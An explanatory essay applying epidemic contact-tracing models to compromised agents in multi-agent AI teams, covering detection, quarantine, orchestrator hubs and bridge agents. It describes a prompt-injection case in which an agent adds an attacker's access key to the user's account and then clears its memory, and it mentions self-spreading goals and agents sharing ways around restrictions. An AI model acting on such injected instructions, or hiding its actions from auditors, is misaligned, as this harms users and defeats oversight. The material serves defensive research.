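Even a complete log of messages and data may not show why an agent acted as it did. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download software and upload it to a code repository. An instruction hidden on the download page makes the agent add an attacker's access key to the user's account and, after more work on the user's task, clear its own working memory. Clearing the memory uses no data from the earlier steps, so a graph of data flow doesn't connect it to the key. An auditor who noticed only the cleared memory could miss the key and leave the attacker with access to the account.

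AgentTracer uses the agent's recorded reasoning to identify which earlier content led to each decision, and links the steps accordingly. It then checks whether the user's request allowed each step, including its action, target and any conditions. It traces the unauthorised steps backward from the one that raised the alarm to the outside content that prompted them.

Yao and colleagues tested it on 600 successful attacks mixed with records of 9,000 normal tool calls. In 94 per cent of cases, it identified the exact log line where the injected instruction had entered. They also compared it with seven other methods on 100 attacks, and those methods found the entry point in 40 to 76 per cent of cases. The table includes two of them, NeuroTaint and AgentArmor, because they made opposite errors.

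| Method | Entry point found | Attack steps found | Reported steps that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

NeuroTaint had done much better in its creators' own tests. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the competing methods from published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

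AgentTracer also depends on a record of the agent's reasoning. When the researchers replaced its graph with one that only linked steps in the order they happened, accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91 to 74 per cent in a separate set of 100 attacks. AgentTracer assumes that attackers cannot alter the logs, and the tests traced attacks within one agent's log, not across a team. Within those limits, it could help a system like Airlock start containment at the source of an attack rather than where its effects appeared.

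### Counting everything delivered as read

A log can also list too many contacts. Airlock avoids missing contacts by assuming that an agent used everything it received, unless the agent declares otherwise. On a busy shared channel, such a rule can stop almost every agent. If opening the July message board had counted as reading everything on it, all 1,200 agents could have been marked as tainted because of a single corrupted message.

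Missing contacts is the worse error when the goal is to stop an outbreak. On the tree-like network with six contacts and p = 0.5, an operator has to catch 60 per cent of contacts. If a log covered contacts between agents as fully as AgentArmor covered attack steps (94 per cent), that would be enough as long as the operator acted in time. NeuroTaint's level of coverage (48 per cent) would not be enough, however quickly the operator acted.

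False contacts stop useful work and take up tracers' time. In simulations by Kojaku and colleagues, raising the tracing probability put more people in isolation but barely changed the number of cases prevented. Farrahi and colleagues gave tracers a fixed budget, and at 8 per cent overlap most of the contacts the tracers followed were false.

The harm from a false contact also depends on where it occurs. In the software company, quarantining the healthy third worker could still prevent a later infection, but quarantining the documentation team's checker at 10:10 would achieve nothing, because the fault doesn't leave the coding team until 10:15. An operator could therefore treat every delivered message as read within the affected team and by its bridge agents, but require evidence that a message was read before stopping agents elsewhere.

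## Which epidemic assumptions hold for agent teams

In Rizi and colleagues' network model, tracers have to catch 60 per cent of contacts on a tree but only 42 per cent in cliques of four. Gaps in the message log reduce the advantage of cliques, and other differences between agents and people can too. The table compares seven assumptions behind the result with what happens in agent teams. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the same example, with six contacts per agent and p = 0.5.

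| Assumption in the epidemic model | What happens in agent teams | Effect on the clique advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Infection can cross every link in both directions | Many messages run one way | Weakens it |
| Each contact catches the infection independently | One message can reach a whole team | Strengthens it if teammates react alike and tracers act in time |
| Tracers act in the same step as the infection | A fault can cross a team before any alert | Weakens it |
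| Every active case triggers tracing | Some compromised agents look normal | Strengthens it if each teammate gives a separate chance of detection |
| Nobody catches the infection twice | A reset agent can be compromised again | Weakens it |
| One person's resistance says nothing about another's | Agents built on one model share weaknesses | Weakens it |
| Holding healthy people costs nothing | A stopped agent does no work | Strengthens it if tracers stop agents singly, weakens it if they stop whole teams |

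### Messages that run one way

Faults spread in both directions through a shared notes file, because every agent that writes to it also reads it. Other links between agents run one way. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped replies among 17,417 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that most went in only one direction.

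One-way links put more contacts at risk. In the epidemic model, a case can infect only five of its six contacts, because the sixth is the one that infected it. If an agent has six readers that never write back, all six are at risk. On a tree, each untraced case then infects an average of 3 others instead of 2.5, and tracers have to catch 67 per cent of contacts instead of 60.

They also make it less useful to hold healthy teammates. Suppose the first worker writes to the second and third, and the second also writes to the third. If the first worker compromises only the second, the third can still be exposed again, so holding it is worthwhile. If the first worker compromises only the third, the second is in no further danger, because the third never writes to it.

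The direction of tracing also affects which agents tracers find. According to *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread* (2020), backward tracing tends to find individuals who can infect many others, while forward tracing tends to find those whom many others can infect. Forward tracing will often find an agent that reads twenty sources and writes to nobody, but stopping that agent protects only its own work.

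It is unclear whether agents form cliques when nobody designs their network. Hou and Ji measured more clustering on Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks they compared it with. But in a sample of 5,000 accounts, they found fewer connected groups of three, including triangles, than in randomised networks with the same numbers of links.

### One message to a whole team

Rizi and colleagues treat each exposure as independent. *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) notes that infections from one person are usually correlated, because somebody who stays infectious longer infects more people. Infections among agents could be much more strongly correlated. Five agents that run the same model and read the same line in a notes file may all adopt it or all ignore it.

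In the extreme case, a fault that enters a clique compromises either everyone or no one. Holding healthy agents then achieves nothing, because no healthy agent has a compromised teammate. But the fault also loses its second chance to reach an agent through a teammate, and this matters more. The reproduction number becomes

R_e = p(1 − α)(n_c − 1)(c − 1)

Tracers then have to catch 50 per cent of contacts in triangles and 33 per cent in cliques of four, compared with 53 and 42 per cent when each teammate reacts independently.

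This gain depends on tracers reaching the readers in time. If six agents read separate messages over an hour, an order sent after ten minutes can still protect most of them, but it protects none of them if all six read one line at the same moment.

### Alerts that arrive after the fault has spread

After an alert, an operator can often act quickly enough. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, 99 per cent of orders to the busiest site took no more than 2.3 seconds. In the smart-home service, the first preventable lamp command typically came well after that. Across the other workflows, tainted agents had by then issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alert came.

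The alert is the slower part. If a fault compromises every member of a clique before the alert, tracing can't protect any of them, and the repeated chances to catch a teammate are gone. The operator can then only stop the fault from spreading beyond the team.

### Weaknesses that teammates share

Valdez and colleagues' rule of quarantining the whole group relies on having several chances to notice a fault. If a monitor catches each compromised agent 30 per cent of the time, it has a 76 per cent chance of catching at least one of four.

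The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor instead recognises a fault either in every agent or in none, four compromised agents are no easier to catch than one. For a fault that every reader adopts, the detection rate needed under the group rule then rises from 50 to 75 per cent in triangles and from 31 to 67 per cent in cliques of four. The higher figures are the same as the thresholds for tracing contacts one at a time.

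*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports evidence of shared blind spots in teams that write and review code. The teams reduced security vulnerabilities by up to 50 per cent overall, but their remaining errors were correlated. After the reviewers judged code ready to deploy, they missed vulnerabilities that the code-writing agent reintroduced in later rounds.

Shared weaknesses also make an average transmission probability misleading. Suppose half of all faults compromise every agent that reads them and the other half compromise none. The average p is 0.5, but each fault that spreads has p = 1. To contain those faults, tracers would have to catch 80 per cent of contacts on a tree, 75 per cent in triangles and 67 per cent in cliques of four. An operator who planned for the average would aim to catch only 42 per cent in cliques of four, too few to contain any fault that spreads.

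Using different models could help. If a random half of the agents ran a model immune to such a fault, the share of contacts that tracers must catch on a tree would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. But the homogenization study found that many blind spots were common to several models, so a second model may not be immune.

Agents can also go wrong together without any contact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a bad tool in a public registry, or a poisoned dataset used to train a common model, can affect agents in organisations that have no direct relationship. Wu and colleagues mention a public wiki, DSEWiki, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. The agents might have told each other about the wiki, found it independently, or had the same information in their tasks.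 Contact tracing helps only if they told each other.

### Agents that come back without immunity

In the epidemic model, a case stops spreading the infection after one step, but a compromised agent may stay compromised much longer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 1,473 agents whose memories contained a self-spreading goal and found no measurable loss of the goal over up to 15 time steps.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in random pairs. In this model, the infection keeps growing if a healthy agent's chance of catching it from an infected partner is more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovering. If agents never recover by themselves, the infection grows whenever there is any chance of catching it.

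In Wu and colleagues' model, a reset session can become susceptible again, which is more dangerous in a clique. If an operator resets three members of a clique of four but misses the fourth, and that agent then exposes each of the others once, the chance that all three stay clean is only 12.5 per cent. On a tree, an agent that tracers miss can re-expose only its own neighbour, because it has no link to the case's other contacts.

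An operator can add some protection during the reset, such as the warning paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. Resetting the whole team and its shared files together would also remove the source of reinfection, but it would discard more useful memory. Selective repair can lose useful memory too. When agents in *MemSecBench* (2026) tried to repair poisoned memories selectively, they passed the test for removing malicious content in 86.3 per cent of cases, but passed the test that also requires preserving harmless memories in only 62.5 per cent.

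### The price of holding healthy agents

Rizi and colleagues' model includes no penalty for quarantining a healthy person, but stopping a healthy agent means losing useful work. Cliques reduce this loss when tracers stop contacts one at a time, but closing whole teams can increase it.

Better detection can also reduce the time lost to quarantine. Nielsen, Sneppen and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in social activity increase efficiency of contact tracing*, simulated COVID-19 using phone data on which of about 1,000 Danish students were near each other. The total time people spent in quarantine rose with the testing rate until each infected person had about a 10 per cent chance of a test. It then fell, because extra testing prevented enough cases to outweigh the increase in quarantines per case. A slightly better monitor could therefore increase the work an operator loses to quarantine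 before further improvements reduce it.

### Illustration 1: repetition against repeated tracing

Reinforcement works against the repeated chances that tracers get in a clique. In the formula that Rizi and colleagues take from Keating and colleagues, a contact that has resisted k − 1 exposures adopts the behaviour at the next one with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − β)^(k − 1)

Here β is the strength of reinforcement. At β = 0, every exposure is equally persuasive, and at β = 1, the second always succeeds. Rizi and colleagues don't combine reinforcement with tracing, but multiplying this formula by (1 − α)^k, the chance of escaping k tracing attempts, gives a simple estimate. With p, α and β all equal to 0.3:

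| Exposure | Chance without reinforcement | Chance with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The second exposure is more dangerous than the first if

[p + (1 − p)β](1 − α)² > p(1 − α)

Dividing by 1 − α and rearranging gives

β > pα/[(1 − p)(1 − α)]

With these numbers, the limit is 0.09/0.49, or about 0.18. If p + α is greater than 1, the limit is above 1 and no amount of reinforcement can outweigh tracing. The earlier worked example meets this condition, with p = 0.5 and α = 0.55.

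Passing the limit doesn't make a clique worse than a tree, because only contacts that escaped the first exposure ever face a second. Putting the higher adoption probabilities into the next-generation matrix gives these reproduction numbers for six contacts per agent:

| Clique size | No reinforcement | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tree-like) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
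| 4 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.01 |

At β = 0.3, the fault still dies out in triangles and cliques of four but not on the tree. Triangles become worse than the tree only when β is above about 0.66, and cliques of four are never worse than the tree at these values of p and α.

The best available measurement suggests that reinforcement is weak or absent. When four teammates backed the unsafe request to Claude Opus 5.5, the approval rate implied that each additional teammate was about half as persuasive as the first.

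Messages that arrive together are a bigger concern. With p = α = 0.3 and no reinforcement, an agent that meets three compromised messages one by one has a 36 per cent chance of becoming an active case. If it reads all three at once and tracers get only one attempt, the chance rises to 46 per cent. Adding reinforcement of β = 0.3 raises it to 62 per cent.

### Illustration 2: spread from team to team

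Most of the calculations so far place every agent in several cliques. A company is more likely to have separate teams with a few links between them, which resembles the household model of Ball and colleagues. In that model, people infect members of their own household easily and anyone else rarely. The number of households that one infected household goes on to infect is

R* = µ × R_G

where µ is the average number of people infected in a household, including the first, and R_G is the average number of people each of them infects elsewhere. For agents, R_G is the number of messages a compromised member sends to other teams, multiplied by the chance that each message compromises its reader.

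Suppose a fault compromises all five members of a team, each sends an average of 0.5 messages to other teams, and p = 0.6:

R* = 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5

The fault spreads from team to team. If the operator stops each team when three members are compromised, R* falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Stopping at four is too late because R* is then 1.2.

Ball and colleagues recommend that vaccination aim first at reducing µ. Agent operators may find it easier to check messages between teams. If a check halves the chance that such a message compromises its reader, R* is 0.75 even when all five members of a team are compromised, and the operators don't have to stop the team.

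Links between teams need more attention as teams grow. If a fault compromises 15 members of a large team, R* exceeds 1 once those members send, on average, more than 0.11 messages each to other teams.

### Why the average hides the bridge agent

If a team of five averages 0.5 outside messages per member, all five may send some, or one bridge agent may send 2.5 and the others none. R* is 1.5 in both cases when the whole team is compromised, but stopping the spread at three members has a different effect in each case.

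A fault from another team arrives through the bridge agent, so that agent is the first member compromised. If it sends its 2.5 messages before the operator acts, R* stays at 1.5 however few teammates are compromised. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II* (Ball, Pellis and Trapman, 2014) allows for this by giving the first case in a household a different number of outside contacts from later cases.

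Holding the bridge agent's outgoing messages would bring R* to zero while its four teammates continued to work. The bridge agent's job could also be split between one agent that receives messages from other teams and another that sends them. A fault would then have to spread from the receiver to the sender before it could leave the team. If it spreads through the other four members in random order and the operator stops the team when three members are compromised, the sender is one of the three half the time, so R* falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

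Removing the links in one direction between two groups can be enough to bring the reproduction number below 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a made-up example with two classes of agent. Within each class, a case produces fewer than one new case on average (0.75 and 0.45), but feedback between the classes raises the overall reproduction number to 1.09. Removing the links in either direction would lower it to 0.75.

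In Papadopoulos and colleagues' test with a single intermediary, the ideas usually stopped spreading, which supports concentrating on bridges. But a bridge agent that readily adopts faults would be worse than no bridge, so it makes sense to run it on the most resistant model available.

### Orchestrators and other hubs

The clique model also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. This rarely holds, because an orchestrator has far more contacts than a worker. An orchestrator is a lead agent that assigns work to others and collects their results.

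Agents that choose whom to talk to also have very uneven numbers of contacts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found a median of 5 contacts per agent on Moltbook, a mean of 19 and a maximum of 16,879. Hou and Ji found that the top 10 per cent of accounts received nearly half of all replies. Whoever replies to an account has probably read its text, so the top accounts could spread a fault widely. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that the agents that start the most interactions hold the Moltbook network together.

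A fault spreads more easily when some agents have many more contacts than others, because an agent with many contacts is both more likely to catch it and able to pass it to more agents. Suppose 90 workers have four contacts each and 10 orchestrators have 24 each, in an otherwise random network. The average is still six, but r − 1 in the tree formula becomes the average of k(k − 1) divided by the average of k, where k is an agent's number of contacts. This is 11 instead of 5, so at p = 0.5 each case produces 5.5 others instead of 2.5. To stop the spread, tracers who treat all contacts alike would have to catch 82 per cent of them instead of 60.

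But the same unevenness helps tracers decide where to look. Tracing the fault forward leads to an orchestrator 40 per cent of the time, and tracing it backward does so 84 per cent of the time. If the operator stopped all ten orchestrators, or reliably checked everything they sent, each case among the workers would produce only 0.9 others on average, even without tracing.

A file can also be a hub. Kojaku and colleagues found that their k² rule for backward tracing also holds for gatherings of k people. By the same reasoning, tracing backward would be about 16 times as likely to lead to a file with 20 readers as to one with five.

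The review *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) reports that backward tracing in Kojaku and colleagues' simulations lowered the epidemic's peak by more than 70 per cent in an artificial network with large hubs, and by about 50 per cent in a network of 567 real people, compared with about 15 per cent in a control group. These figures are probably too high, given the criticism that the simulations overestimate how well tracing works.

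Attacks on orchestrators do more damage when they succeed, but they do not succeed unusually often. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 28 per cent for attacks that spread through the orchestrator and 31 per cent for attacks passed between agents in messages, but the orchestrator attacks had the greatest impact per success. The choice of model can matter more than the layout. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a star with an orchestrator at the centre was by far the riskiest layout for Qwen3-VL, with a harm rate of 37 per cent, while GPT-5.4's harm rate was 3 per cent or below in every layout.

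A star network has no clustering, because the workers are in contact only with the central agent. An attack on it can still be easy to contain. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a case in which a detector wrongly flagged a healthy central agent. The attack had reached that agent from one of the workers, and the mistake stopped it from spreading further. However, the workers have nobody to coordinate them while the central agent is in quarantine.

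### Uneven contacts or clustering?

Nielsen and colleagues came close to separating the two effects. They simulated their epidemic on the students' real contacts and on two altered networks. The first kept each student's number of contacts but shuffled whom they met, which removed most of the group structure. The second kept only the average number of contacts. Without tracing, the epidemic reached 76 per cent of people on the real network and 98 per cent on the second altered network.

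When 15 minutes of contact with a known case was enough to trigger quarantine, tracing limited the epidemic to 22–23 per cent of people on both the real and the shuffled networks. Tracing did much worse when everyone had similar numbers of contacts. Most of the benefit therefore came from differences in how many contacts people had, and group structure added little.

Group structure became important when quarantine required more than two hours of contact. Tracing then worked clearly better on the real network than on either altered one, possibly because students met the same people repeatedly. About 30 per cent of their contacts lasting at least an hour recurred the following week, but none did after shuffling. Shuffling also removed clustering, so the result doesn't show whether repeated meetings or clustering helped.

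An operator who stops every agent that has read even one tainted message is in a similar position to the tracers who used the 15-minute rule, and might gain more from watching the orchestrators than from rearranging the teams. Stable teams would matter more to an operator who saves work by stopping only agents that have exchanged many messages with a compromised one.
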